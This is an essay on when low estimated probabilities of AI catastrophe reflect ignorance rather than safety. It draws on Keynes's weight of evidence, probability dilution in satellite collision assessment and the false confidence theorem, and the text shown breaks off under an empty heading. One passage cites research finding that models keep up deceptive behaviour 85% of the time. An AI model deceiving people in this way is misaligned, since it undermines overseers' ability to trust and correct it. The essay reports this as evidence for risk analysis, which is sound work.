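# When low estimated probabilities of AI catastrophe reflect ignorance rather than safety

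## What a low probability can mean

Researchers, forecasters and the heads of AI companies have published estimates of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, ranging from practically zero to near certainty. How reassuring a low estimate is depends on the evidence behind it. The same is true of estimates for any accident that has rarely or never happened.

Two people might both put the chance of a disaster at 1%. The first insures cargo ships on an established route. She has records of 5,000 voyages, and the ship sank on 50 of them. The second has to decide whether to approve the first voyage of a ship with a new kind of hull, which nobody has sailed or tested. He worries about a hidden flaw that would sink any ship of the type, and puts the chance of one at 1% because that seems a suitably small number.

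If each of them must decide today about one ship, the two figures lead to the same decision, since the expected loss is a hundredth of the ship and its cargo in either case. With a hundred ships, their risks differ. The insurer should expect to lose about one. Her chance of losing at least one is about 63%, and she can practically rule out losing them all. The man with the new hull has a 99% chance of losing no ships to the flaw and a 1% chance of losing the entire fleet. He also has more to gain from waiting. One more sinking would move the insurer's figure only from 1% to 1.02%, so she would learn little from another trial, whereas he could find out whether the hull has the flaw by sending out one empty ship.

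Her records would also have revealed a mistake. If the true rate had been 3%, about 150 ships would have sunk, and she would have estimated about 3%. He would have estimated 1% whether the design was safe or dangerous.

### Randomness and ignorance

The insurer's uncertainty is mostly aleatory, meaning it comes from real variation in outcomes, as in the roll of a die. The uncertainty about the hull is epistemic, meaning it comes from lack of knowledge about something that may already be fixed, such as what is inside a wrapped present. *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) makes the same distinction for collisions in orbit, where it is easy to miss. Radar measurements of a satellite contain random errors, but the satellite itself follows one definite path, and at its next close approach to another object it will either hit or miss.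 Past a certain point, worse tracking data lower the computed probability of a hit, an effect known as probability dilution.

Most practical questions mix randomness with ignorance. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, pictures a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. Chance determines which face will land upwards, but the person's uncertainty about the three unseen faces comes from ignorance, which turning the die over would remove. Lohn expects uncertainty about existential risk from AI to remain mainly epistemic, or due to ignorance, for some time. One of his examples is evidence that models keep up deceptive behaviour 85% of the time. That frequency is usable, but it leaves open when a model would begin to deceive anyone outside the experiment and how society would respond.

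Probability has two common readings. As a long-run frequency, it is the share of trials in which an event occurs when the trials go on indefinitely. A fair coin, for example, lands heads half the time. As a degree of belief, it measures confidence. A man on a train may be 80% sure that he locked his front door, although the door is already either locked or not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) also separates how confident a person is from how strongly the evidence supports a claim. All these readings use the same arithmetic, so "1%" alone doesn't show which one the writer meant.

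Statisticians have long argued over whether the degree-of-belief reading is legitimate. According to Balch and colleagues, Bayesians accept giving a probability to an event that is not random, while frequentists reject this. Human extinction cannot be observed over repeated trials, so anyone who gives a probability for it is stating a degree of belief, whatever their view of the dispute.

Degrees of belief ought to move with evidence. The probability someone holds before taking a piece of evidence into account is the prior, and the probability held afterwards is the posterior: a cook may be 95% sure that an egg is fresh, crack it open, smell it, and be almost certain that it is not. The standard rule for the change is

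P(claim given evidence) = P(claim and evidence) / P(evidence).

Suppose that a ship with a flawed hull has a 50% chance of sinking on each voyage and that a ship with a sound hull never sinks. The prior probability of a flaw is 1%. If the first voyage ends safely, the posterior is (0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 1), or about 0.5%. Ten safe voyages would lower it to roughly one in 100,000. If the ship has made no voyages, the man has no results to update on, and the figure he gives his employer is simply his prior.

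Additivity requires the probabilities of a claim and its denial to sum to one, so a forecaster who gives rain a 30% chance also gives a dry day 70%. This is reasonable for a die or a coin, but it has an awkward result when the forecaster is ignorant. Someone who gives disaster a 1% chance also gives safety 99%, even if they have no evidence about either. Some methods give up additivity for that reason and separate belief, the support the evidence gives a claim, from plausibility, which is one minus the support it gives the denial.

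### How much evidence there is

In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes separated the balance of the evidence, or how far it favours a claim, from the amount of relevant evidence, which he called the weight of an argument. The insurer has weight that the man with the new hull lacks. New relevant evidence may raise or lower a probability, but it always adds weight. In Keynes's metaphor, weight measures the sum of the favourable and unfavourable evidence, while probability measures the difference.

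He illustrated the point with two urns of black and white balls. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) does the same with coins. Suppose one coin has landed heads on 50 of 100 tosses, and nobody has ever tossed the other or knows anything about its bias. The probability of heads on the next toss is one half for both, for the first coin because the data support that figure and for the second because nothing favours either side. If each coin is then tossed once and lands heads, the probability of another head rises from 50% to 50.5% for the first coin and to 67% for the second, assuming every possible bias was equally likely before any tosses.

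Before those tosses, both coins had the same probability, and nobody could have told from that number which coin's estimate would change. A single probability can represent only the balance of the evidence.

Defenders of ordinary probability reply that a complete probability model does contain the difference between the two coins. As the extra toss showed, the coins differ in resilience, the degree to which a probability holds steady as new evidence comes in. This reply seems right, and it narrows the complaint to the single figure that somebody extracts from the model and publishes, which is usually all that a minister or a company board will see.

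Keynes denied that a weightier argument, one based on more evidence, is "more likely to be right". An estimated probability of AI catastrophe based on thin evidence may be exactly what that evidence supports, and the lack of evidence doesn't indicate that the danger is really large. Keynes also held that the argument for a claim always has the same weight as the argument for its denial, so a person with little evidence that AI is dangerous has equally little weight of evidence behind the conclusion that it is safe.

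Keynes distinguished weight from precision. More evidence usually narrows the range of likely values, but he constructed a case in which it eliminates some of the middle values and so widens the spread. He also thought that people can seldom compare the weights of two arguments unless one body of evidence contains the other.

Keynes was openly unsure about the idea's practical use, because he could not think of a clear example in which weight ought to change a decision. The case of the two ships is a partial example, since only the man with the new hull has good reason to delay and test. Keynes did accept that when knowledge is slight and could be increased, the best course is often to acquire more of it, though he saw no principle for deciding when to stop. He kept the distinction between weight and probability in his later economics. *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments* (1990)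 quotes a footnote from his *General Theory* in which he explains that by "very uncertain" he does not mean "very improbable", and refers the reader back to his chapter on weight.

People disagree about how much evidence lies behind estimates of AI catastrophe. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that extinction caused by AI is so unlike anything in the past that experience cannot supply its odds. Forecasters still reason from the past. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of work by 22 people, half of them sceptical of the danger and half concerned about it. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, while the sceptics started from the observation that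 the world usually changes slowly. The two groups disagreed about which observation is relevant. Discussion does not readily settle such disagreements. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on an earlier forecasting tournament in which specialists and generalists argued for four months without either side materially changing the other's view.

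Estimates can agree closely even when little evidence supports them. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the same question about existential risk. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. Among 1,321 AI researchers who had answered the same question, the median was 5%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. Kauk considers it unlikely that the models' answers are independent judgments, because the models have probably absorbed published estimates in training. If so, 241 similar answers add very little to the evidence.

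### What counts as an AI catastrophe

"AI catastrophe" covers outcomes that differ greatly in severity. Existential catastrophe is at the severe end. *Extinction of the human species* gives the usual definition, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which covers both the premature extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth and the permanent, drastic destruction of its potential. Extinction alone is not an adequate definition, as Greaves argues in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. The question that Kauk reused likewise covers "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

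Other studies use a far lower threshold for catastrophe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a catastrophe could be more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion. A single bad hurricane can cost that much. The study's 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each at least a 10% probability of catastrophe within five years, assuming business as usual.

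Remarks by prominent individuals are even less precise. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has estimated a 10–25% chance that something goes "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has estimated a 20% chance that AI "turns out catastrophic". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes both. Neither phrase specifies how many people would die, or by when. Such figures are nevertheless listed side by side. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) includes a list with estimates as high as 99.9%, but cautions that "doom" may mean existential catastrophe, extinction or permanent disempowerment.

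Changing the question can change an estimate more than any argument does. By the end of the Forecasting Research Institute's project, the sceptics' median for an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12% and the concerned group's was 20%. When asked about a broader set of harms over the next thousand years, including major declines in population and very low reported well-being, the sceptics gave 30%, 250 times their earlier figure, and the concerned group gave 40%. Both the list of harms and the deadline had changed, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributed, but readers need to know which harms and what period a low estimate covers before they can take comfort from it.

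AI companies face a similar problem when they decide whether to release a system. Some now plan to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The method began in the British nuclear industry in 1965, and according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the safety frameworks of Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include it.

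A safety case need not contain a probability, but its conclusion may read the same whether the evidence behind it is plentiful or scarce. When does a low estimated probability of catastrophe reflect safety rather than missing evidence?

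## Probability dilution in satellite collision assessment

Satellite operators also have to judge whether a low probability reflects safety or ignorance, and their case is simple enough to calculate. When a working satellite is due to pass close to another object in orbit, an event known as a conjunction, its operator has to decide whether to move the satellite. A manoeuvre uses fuel, interrupts the satellite's work and can go wrong, for instance if a thruster sticks. A collision would probably destroy the satellite and leave debris in orbits that others use. Operators usually compute a probability of collision and move the satellite if that probability exceeds a threshold.

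### Computing the probability of a collision

Software first fits an orbit to each object's tracking data, such as radar and optical measurements, then extends both orbits to the moment of closest approach. The distance between the two predicted positions is the estimated miss distance, D. The software also estimates the position uncertainty, S. This is the standard deviation of the prediction's error, so the error in any one direction is smaller than S about two-thirds of the time.

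S combines the errors for both objects and depends mostly on the object with the poorer tracking. *Conjunction Assessment Requirements for NASA Spacecraft* (Newman, 2026) shows a high-risk case in which NASA knows the position of its own satellite well but the position of an approaching piece of debris very badly. If the two uncertainties were 10 metres and 300 metres, the combined uncertainty would be 300.2 metres, because the squares add. Knowing the satellite's position perfectly would reduce the combined uncertainty by less than 20 centimetres.

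Most objects that meet in low orbit approach each other at around 10 kilometres per second, according to NASA's *Step 2*, a guide to assessing close approaches. The encounter is brief and both objects follow nearly straight lines through it, so analysts need to consider only the plane at right angles to the relative motion. They treat each object as a sphere and call the sum of the two radii R. With one object at the centre of the plane, the two collide if the other crosses the plane within a distance R of that centre. This disc of radius R is the failure region, the set of possible states of the world in which the accident happens.

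The analyst then covers the plane with a bell-shaped (normal) distribution, centred on the predicted crossing point, and works out how much of it lies over the disc:

P = ∫∫ (1/2πS²) exp(−r²/2S²) dA,

where r is the distance from the predicted crossing point and the integral runs over the disc. Real uncertainty is usually larger in one direction than in another, which stretches the bell, but the round version that Balch and colleagues use is enough to show the effect.

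If the best estimate is a direct hit, D is zero and the integral has an exact solution:

P = 1 − exp(−R²/2S²).

For other values of D, computers evaluate the integral numerically. When S is several times R, a good approximation is

P ≈ (R²/2S²) × exp(−D²/2S²).

Here R²/2S² is roughly the collision probability for a predicted direct hit, and it shrinks as S grows. The exponential factor reduces that probability when the prediction is a miss. As S grows, this factor approaches 1 and the reduction disappears, because a poor prediction of a miss is weak evidence that the satellites will miss.

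### Why worse data raise the probability and then lower it

Suppose two satellites have a combined radius of 5 metres and an estimated miss distance, based on tracking data, of 25 metres. The ratio of distance to radius, D/R, is then 5. Balch and colleagues calculated the collision probability for this ratio at four levels of uncertainty. The probabilities depend only on the ratios between radius, miss distance and uncertainty, so they would be the same if all three were larger by the same factor.

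| S/R | S | R²/2S² | exp(−D²/2S²) | Computed P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 8 m | 0.195 | 0.008 | 0.0021 |
| 3.5 | 17.5 m | 0.041 | 0.36 | 0.0147 |
| 20 | 100 m | 0.00125 | 0.97 | 0.0012 |
| 160 | 800 m | 0.00002 | 1.00 | 0.00002 |

The last column comes from the full integral. The approximation is good in every row except the top one, where S is too close to R and the approximation would give 0.0015.

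The bell is like a heap of sand whose peak is 25 metres from the centre of the disc. When S is 8 metres, the heap is steep and little sand reaches the disc. As S grows, the heap spreads and more sand reaches the disc, which holds about 1.5% of the total when S is 17.5 metres. But the amount of sand is fixed, so a heap that keeps spreading eventually becomes thin everywhere. When S is 800 metres, the sand around the disc is almost level, and the disc holds only 0.002% of the total.

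In the approximation, P peaks when S is D/√2, about 0.71 times the estimated miss distance. Past the peak, more uncertainty lowers the probability, and well past it, each doubling of S cuts the probability to about a quarter. Between the second and fourth rows of the table, the uncertainty grows 46-fold and the computed risk falls by a factor of about 750. This fall is probability dilution. *Overcoming Dilution of Collision Probability in Satellite Conjunction Analysis via Confidence Distribution* notes that the assessed risk converges to zero as noise in the data increases.

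Operators usually move along this curve from large S to small S. Hejduk, Snow and Newman describe a typical event in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*. It is first identified about seven days before the encounter, when S is large because errors grow with the length of the prediction. Over the following days S shrinks and P climbs to a peak, then drops sharply if the objects are going to miss. A rising P during the week is therefore normal even for a harmless encounter. In practice P changes less smoothly, since each batch of tracking data also changes D. The operator typically has to commit to a manoeuvre about two days before the encounter, when P may still be on the diluted side of the peak.

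### A ceiling on the computed risk

Poor data also limit how high the probability can be. For a given S, P is highest when the estimated trajectory is a direct hit, and even then it is only 1 − exp(−R²/2S²). At S/R = 10 this maximum is 0.5%, so the analyst will be at least 99.5% confident of safety whatever the data are, even if the satellites are on course to collide. At S/R = 100 the minimum confidence is 99.995%.

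Ratios like these are common. Balch and colleagues point out that satellites are metres across, while the uncertainty in their positions is usually hundreds of metres and can reach kilometres for predictions more than a week ahead. They call the resulting error false confidence, and prove a theorem showing that it occurs well beyond satellites.

An operator could try to compensate by treating even small probabilities as dangerous. Balch and colleagues tested this idea using a threshold of 4.4 × 10⁻⁴, or about 1 in 2,300. They say NASA's conjunction assessment group treats any probability above that threshold as high risk. They simulated the estimates that random tracking errors would produce if two satellites were heading for a direct hit.

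At S/R = 10, the computed probability exceeded the threshold 91.2% of the time, and a glancing collision gave almost the same result. At S/R = 20, the figure dropped to 64.8%. Above a ratio of about 33.7, the computed probability never exceeded the threshold, because the maximum possible P was below it. For satellites with a combined radius of 5 metres, that ratio corresponds to an S of roughly 170 metres.

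These percentages are detection rates, the chances that a test reveals a danger when one is present. Morris, Hejduk and Newman, in *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*, approximate the rate for a threshold T as 1 − 2TS²/R², or zero where that expression is negative. This follows from the approximation for P. If the true miss distance is zero, random errors make exp(−D²/2S²) equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and P exceeds T when that value is above 2TS²/R².

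NASA now requires action above a lower threshold of 1 in 10,000. By the same formula, the detection rate is then 98% at S/R = 10 and 92% at S/R = 20, and it falls to zero at an S/R of about 71. For the 5-metre pair, that is an uncertainty of about 350 metres, which is still within the ordinary range.

Morris and colleagues applied the formula to three spacecraft's close approaches between 2021 and 2024, assuming that operators must decide one day ahead. On average, the 10⁻⁴ threshold would catch 71% of collisions with tracked objects for Terra, an Earth-observing satellite, 70% for the weather satellite NOAA 20, and 39% for the Fermi space telescope. These rates depend on a model of measurement error, which could be wrong. Even so, they indicate that judging the threshold by the collision probabilities themselves can overstate its protection. Summing Terra's risk with and without manoeuvres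 suggests that the threshold removes 91% of it, although the threshold would be expected to catch only 71% of collisions.

Lowering the threshold further would catch more collisions, but the detection rate would still vary with data quality. Balch and colleagues conclude that an operator who wants a constant detection rate would need a different threshold for every conjunction.

### A satellite whose path really varies

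Balch and colleagues accept the arithmetic of dilution and describe a case in which it gives the right answer. Two satellites are certain to collide unless one changes course. One of them is tumbling, and its operator can fire a thruster but cannot control the direction or strength of the push. If these pushes scatter the satellite's path around the collision course with a standard deviation of S, the chance of a collision is again 1 − exp(−R²/2S²). More variance lowers the risk in this case because it makes a large deflection more likely. If 1,000 operators tried this with S/R = 10, about five of the satellites would still collide.

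If 1,000 pairs of satellites are on course for a direct hit and tracking deteriorates until S/R is 10, the highest probability anyone can compute for any pair is 0.5%. All 1,000 pairs still collide, because poorer tracking changes the estimates but not the satellites' paths. An operator could not identify these pairs in advance, and most encounters with data this poor will end in a miss.

### The conditions for dilution

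Balch and colleagues argue that the same overall pattern would appear with irregularly shaped satellites and with distributions other than the bell curve, because the failure region would still be limited in extent. As the distribution spreads, a shrinking share of it falls inside that region.

An unbounded failure region behaves differently. Suppose a lorry is about to cross a bridge that collapses under any weight above 100 tonnes, and the best estimate of the lorry's weight is 80 tonnes. If the estimate has a standard deviation of 10 tonnes, the probability of collapse is 2.3%. With a standard deviation of 40 tonnes it is 31%, and further uncertainty would push it towards 50%. Worse data always make this crossing look more dangerous, because every weight above the limit counts as a failure.

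Dilution also requires a distribution that keeps spreading as the data get worse, and the standard calculation has one because of a hidden starting assumption. Measurement errors determine how estimates scatter around the true miss, but the operator needs to know where the true miss is likely to lie given one estimate. Morris and colleagues show that the standard formula gets from the first to the second by assuming that every point on the plane was equally likely before any data came in. Nearly all points on an unlimited plane are far from the disc, so this assumption implies a near-zero probability of collision, and P moves back toward that value as the data get worse.

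A different prior could keep the estimated probability from falling as tracking data get worse. If an operator had good records showing that 1 in 100,000 similar encounters ended in a collision, and used that figure as the prior, useless tracking data would leave the probability at 1 in 100,000.

A bounded failure region and a spreading probability distribution are enough to lower the estimated probability of failure, as with the tumbling satellite. The lower estimate is misleading when the uncertainty is about a fixed fact, such as the path of a satellite that nobody will move.

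### How NASA handles the dilution region

Balch and colleagues trace the effect to a 2003 conference paper by Salvatore Alfano, *Relating Position Uncertainty to Maximum Conjunction Probability*. Several aerospace researchers later proposed risk measures that do not fall as uncertainty grows. Balch and colleagues complain that these researchers treated the oddity of dilution as proof that it was wrong, without explaining the error.

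The 2023 edition of NASA's collision avoidance handbook credits Alfano with the term "probability dilution" and says that a low probability does not guarantee safety. It compares the problem to guessing whether two cars in a large car park are next to each other. Someone who knows the cars are on opposite sides can be confident they are not adjacent. Someone with no idea where they are would also bet that they are not, but only because the car park has so many spaces.

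Engineers call the part of the curve before the peak, where the data are good, the robust region. They call the part beyond the peak the dilution region. A probability above the threshold counts as risky in either region. Below the threshold, Hejduk and colleagues label an event "Safe" if it is in the robust region and "No Conclusion" if it is in the dilution region.

Operators usually leave the satellite where it is after a "No Conclusion" result. NASA's 2023 handbook does not require a manoeuvre for these events, and likens them to the roughly 85% of conjunctions that involve untracked objects, a risk that operators already accept. It recommends gathering more tracking data where possible, but that may not be enough. In *Efforts in Solving the Dilution Problem for Orbital Collisions*, Miller tested new ways of assigning sensors to objects and found that they could reduce dilution but might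 still leave some collisions undetected.

For a collision that would create a lot of debris, the handbook suggests a check based on Alfano's work. The analyst keeps the estimated miss distance, shrinks the uncertainty until P peaks, and compares that maximum with the threshold. Hejduk and colleagues apply this check to two real events. In one, P rises from 6.3 × 10⁻⁹ to 4.6 × 10⁻⁶, still well below 10⁻⁴. In the other, it rises from 6.9 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.6 × 10⁻⁴, which would justify considering a manoeuvre. P can later exceed the calculated maximum, because further tracking usually changes the estimated miss distance too.

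In the handbook's August 2026 edition, NASA (2026) recommends a manoeuvre if the probability exceeds 1 in 10,000 or if the estimated miss distance, D, is smaller than the combined radius, R, though operators may choose more cautious methods. The miss-distance rule still applies when the data predict a direct hit but dilution has pushed the probability below the threshold. However, it would seldom catch a real collision in those conditions. If two satellites were truly on course for a direct hit and S/R were 100, the data would put D below R only about once in 20,000 cases.

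## The false confidence theorem

Balch and colleagues defined false confidence in general terms and proved that almost any probability distribution a statistician would infer from data produces false confidence in at least one claim.

### Defining false confidence

Any method that learns from noisy data will sometimes favour a false claim, just as a good medical test will occasionally give a healthy patient a positive result. False confidence is more serious, because the method regularly gives a high degree of belief to the same false claim. Formally, a method has false confidence in a claim A if A is false and

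Pr(Bel(A) ≥ 1 − α) ≥ p,

where 1 − α and p are both unacceptably high. The right-hand column of this table applies the definition to two satellites on a collision course, with tracking so poor that the position uncertainty is ten times their combined radius.

| Symbol | Meaning | Satellite example |
|---|---|---|
| θ | The true value of the unknown quantity | The real miss distance |
| A | A claim about θ | "The satellites will miss" |
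| Bel(A) | The belief that the method gives A, based on the data | One minus the computed collision probability |
| 1 − α | A high level of belief | 99.5% |
| p | How often Bel(A) reaches that level | 100% |

The definition combines two kinds of probability. Bel(A) is a degree of belief about something fixed, while p is a long-run frequency. If the tracking stations repeated their measurements many times, with the satellites on the same paths but new random errors each time, p would be the share of repeats in which the analyst was at least 99.5% confident of a miss.

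What counts as "unacceptably high" depends on the stakes. An operator might tolerate a method that wrongly declares safety in one of a hundred impending collisions, but would hardly tolerate one that does so in all of them.

### The theorem and its proof

Under the theorem, for any true value θ, any α above zero and any p below one, there is a false claim that gets belief of at least 1 − α with a frequency of at least p.

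The theorem requires that the method represent belief about a continuous quantity, such as a distance, as a density curve with a finite peak. Most posteriors that Bayesians use in practice meet this condition, as do distributions from some non-Bayesian methods.

The proof constructs the false claim. Density is belief per unit of length (or of area or volume, if there are several unknowns), so the belief in a region cannot exceed the region's size multiplied by the height of the peak. That height may vary with the data, so let η be a height that the peak stays at or below with a frequency of at least p. Now draw a region B around the truth, with size α/η. Whenever the peak is no higher than η,

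Bel(B) ≤ (α/η) × η = α.

Let A be the claim that the truth lies outside B. This claim is false, because B surrounds the truth. But additivity requires the beliefs in A and B to sum to one, so

Bel(A) = 1 − Bel(B) ≥ 1 − α,

and this happens with a frequency of at least p.

Suppose a parcel weighs exactly 500 grams, and the errors of a kitchen scale have a standard deviation of 1 gram. An analyst who starts with a flat prior, treating all weights as equally likely, gets a bell curve centred on whatever the scale reads. The peak of this curve is 1/√(2π), or about 0.4 per gram, so an interval 0.1 grams wide can never contain more than 4% of the probability. The analyst will therefore always be at least 96% sure that the weight is not between 499.95 and 500.05 grams, even though it is. If the scale reads 502 grams, the analyst will be 99.5% sure of this.

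A narrower interval would make the error more extreme. With a width of 0.0025 grams, the false claim would always get a probability of at least 99.9%. More data would confine the effect to smaller intervals but not remove it. Averaging 100 readings reduces the standard error to 0.1 grams, but an interval 0.01 grams wide would still get at most 4%, leaving at least 96% for the false claim.

This should not worry people who post parcels, because the analyst would doubt every other interval of that width equally, and would be right about nearly all of them. A reader commenting on the online essay *the false confidence theorem and bayesian reasoning* compares the proof to drawing a tiny circle around a bullet hole and noting that, before the shot, the bullet seemed almost certain to land elsewhere.

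### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem proves that such claims always exist, but not that any claim of practical interest is one of them. Its proof uses the true value to construct a claim, which an analyst who doesn't know that value could not do.

Balch and colleagues accept that nobody would seek out a claim like the one in their proof, but they reply that a risk analyst does not choose the claim. A satellite operator has to know whether two satellites will collide, however badly the method handles that question. The theorem rules out any general limit on how bad the false confidence can be, so the analyst has to work out how much belief the method would give the particular claim over repeated sets of data.

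This is a good answer to the complaint that the claims are contrived, but it depends more on the satellite calculations than on the theorem. Citing the theorem against a different probability, without making a similar calculation, does not show that anything is wrong with that probability. In an earlier version of their paper, Balch and colleagues concluded that frequentists seemed to be right about probabilities for non-random events and Bayesians wrong. In the final version, they say only that computing such probabilities is not always sensible or harmless.

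In *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference*, Martin (2019) gives another reason for concern: analysts generally don't know which claims have the problem. A great attraction of a posterior distribution is that it can answer any question about the unknowns. Users of statistical software will ask all sorts of questions, and the developer can't warn them about every bad one. This argument is weaker for an analyst with a single question, who can test the method on that question.

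Martin also says that false confidence is not a concern when the analyst has genuine prior information. The method's performance is then an average over the situations the prior describes, whereas the theorem holds one true value fixed.

### Where false confidence occurs

Some claims are not prone to false confidence. One example is the claim that the lorry approaching the bridge is within the 100-tonne limit. If the analyst again starts from a flat prior and the lorry is in fact too heavy, random weighing errors have at most a 5% chance of making the analyst at least 95% confident that it is light enough, however poor the scales are. A bell curve centred on the estimate correctly handles claims like this one, which concern one quantity and have a single cut-off.

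The claim that two satellites will miss is different because its denial, a collision, occupies a small disc. Balch and colleagues warn, however, that false confidence does not require the truth to lie in a small region. Describing the positions and velocities of both satellites at closest approach takes twelve numbers. A collision restricts only some combinations of these numbers and leaves the rest free, so the collision region is infinitely large in the full twelve-dimensional space.

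*An exposition of the false confidence theorem* (Carmichael and Williams, 2018) looks for larger regions in standard statistical problems. In one case, an analyst sees one random number from between 0 and 10 and another from between 0 and 1, and has to estimate the product of the two upper limits without knowing either. The true product is 10. In practically every simulation, the posterior put at least half of its probability on the false claim that the product lies outside the range from 4 to 16. The width of that range, 12, is greater than the true product.

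The problem was worse when the analyst estimated a ratio by taking two averages, each from 100 measurements, and dividing the first by the second. The true averages were 0.1 and 0.01, so the true ratio was 10. Each estimated average had a standard error of 0.1, ten times the true value of the denominator, so the analyst could not tell from the data whether the denominator was positive. In more than 80% of simulations, the analysis assigned a probability of at least 95% to the false claim that the ratio was outside the range from 6 to 14.

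Martin's 2019 paper has a similar example in which the region containing the truth has no upper limit. The unknown is the ratio of a standard deviation to a mean, and its true value is again 10. Martin simulated 1,000 data sets of ten observations each, using a prior that other statisticians had designed for this quantity. The false claim that the ratio is 9 or less often got a probability close to 1. A ratio above 9 requires the mean to fall in a narrow range, above zero but less than a ninth of the standard deviation, and ten observations cannot locate the mean nearly that precisely. Martin concedes that such problems may not be practical, but thinks they are good tests of a theory.

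These examples all involve a non-linear function of several unknowns, such as a product, a ratio or a distance. Carmichael and Williams suspect that such functions play a key role in the more extreme cases. *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?* (Martin, 2024) proves a result that partly explains why. It covers claims that the truth lies outside a convex region, meaning one with no dents or holes, when the truth is actually on the region's edge.

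The argument is easiest to see with a disc that has the true point on its edge and a tangent drawn at that point. The claim that the truth lies beyond the tangent has a single cut-off, like the claim about the lorry, so random errors make the belief in it equally likely to take any value between 0 and 100%. The claim that the truth lies outside the disc is false, yet it always gets more belief than the first claim, because it covers everything beyond the tangent and also some of the plane on the near side.

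The disc need not be small. In Martin's example, its radius equals the standard error, and the false claim always gets a probability above 60%. The example is the satellite problem with a position uncertainty equal to the combined radius, so the formula for a predicted direct hit gives the exact minimum, exp(−1/2), or about 61%. The minimum would be the same if the truth were at the centre of the disc.

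A guaranteed belief of 61% is much milder false confidence than a guaranteed belief of 99.5%. Martin counts a claim as having false confidence if, for some α, it gets belief of 1 − α or more with a frequency above α, which is a weaker requirement than the theorem's. He conjectures that all non-linear claims have at least mild false confidence, but says that determining exactly which claims have it, and how severely, is still an open problem.

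### Why the authors blame additivity

Balch and colleagues trace false confidence to the additivity of probability. Very poor tracking data give an analyst little reason to believe in either a collision or a miss, but the two probabilities must add up to one, so any probability the analyst doesn't assign to a collision goes to a miss.

If the parcel's possible weights are divided into intervals 0.1 grams wide, no interval gets more than 4% probability, and only one contains the true weight. The others therefore have at least 96% between them. Those near the reading each keep a little probability because the data do not fully rule them out. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026) gives the key idea behind the theorem as the fact that a false claim can consist of many smaller false claims, none of which the evidence has ruled out.

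The last step of the proof uses additivity to turn low belief in the small region into high belief that the truth lies outside it. *No-prior Bayes reIMagined* (2025) points out that the proof fails without that assumption. A non-additive method could give 4% belief to the interval around 500 grams and 10% to everything outside it, leaving the other 86% uncommitted.

The theorem also applies to additive methods that use no prior, so changing the prior cannot protect every claim from false confidence. But an additive method can still be reliable for one claim. Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, built a probability distribution for the miss distance from how random errors scatter its estimate. They simulated two satellites that would only just collide. Their method gave a miss more than 95% confidence in only about 5% of data sets, even when the data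 were very noisy. The standard method did so more often as the noise grew.

Cunen and colleagues said that such distributions are free of false confidence. Martin, Balch and Ferson (2021), in *Response to the comment Confidence in confidence distributions!*, showed that this was too broad. They set the true distance at 2 and used the same distribution to calculate confidence in the false claim that the distance is either at most 1.5 or at least 2.5. The result tended to be close to 1. But they accepted that the method is workable for the satellite operator's question, which has a single cut-off on distance.

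Additivity therefore makes a method unreliable for some claims, but the analyst has some control over which ones. *Efficiency of Valid Inferential Models* (2026) similarly concludes that additive methods have to limit the claims for which they guarantee reliability. An operator who cares only about collisions could accept that limit, but someone who wants a single method to be reliable for every claim has to give up additivity.

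Giving up additivity is not enough to prevent false confidence, as Balch and colleagues point out, because a method can be only slightly non-additive. Suppose the analyst with the parcel multiplies every probability by 0.99 and leaves the remaining 1% uncommitted. The beliefs in a claim and its denial now sum to 99%, but the false claim about the parcel still gets at least 95%. Martin and colleagues mention a published non-additive method for estimating proportions that also turned out to have false confidence.

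Balch and colleagues therefore add a separate requirement, the validity criterion, which limits how often a method may give high belief to a false claim. A method that never gave any belief to either a collision or a miss would satisfy this criterion for both claims, but it would not help an operator decide whether to move a satellite.

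## When a low probability from poor data is correct

The validity criterion is based on how a method performs when a claim is false. Many Bayesians would instead judge a method by its performance over all the encounters an operator faces, nearly all of which end in a miss. By that standard, a low collision probability from poor data can be correct.

### Average accuracy and missed collisions

Suppose an operator's satellites pass within 10 kilometres of other objects a million times, and the true crossing points are spread evenly over a disc of that radius. If the combined radius of the two objects is 10 metres, the crossing points that result in a collision cover (10/10,000)², or one millionth, of the disc. About one pass in a million will therefore end in a collision.

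If the tracking stations return pure noise, the operator has only the overall frequency of one collision per million passes to go on, and should give every pass a collision probability of one in a million. That estimate is accurate on average. An operator who raised it to one in a thousand as a precaution would be predicting a thousand collisions per million passes instead of one.

An operator who moves a satellite only when the probability of collision exceeds 1 in 10,000 would never move one, and so would fail to prevent any real collision. Before the one pass that ended in a collision, the operator would have been 99.9999% confident of a miss.

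These facts are compatible because they concern different sets of passes. Average accuracy depends on how many of all the passes given a certain probability ended in a collision, which here is one in a million. The error rate given the truth is the share of real collisions that the operator judged safe, which here is 100%. Balch and colleagues measure this error rate when they assess a method on pairs of satellites that are certain to collide. The operator in this example would need about a billion passes to meet 1,000 such pairs.

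### Worse data and the average probability

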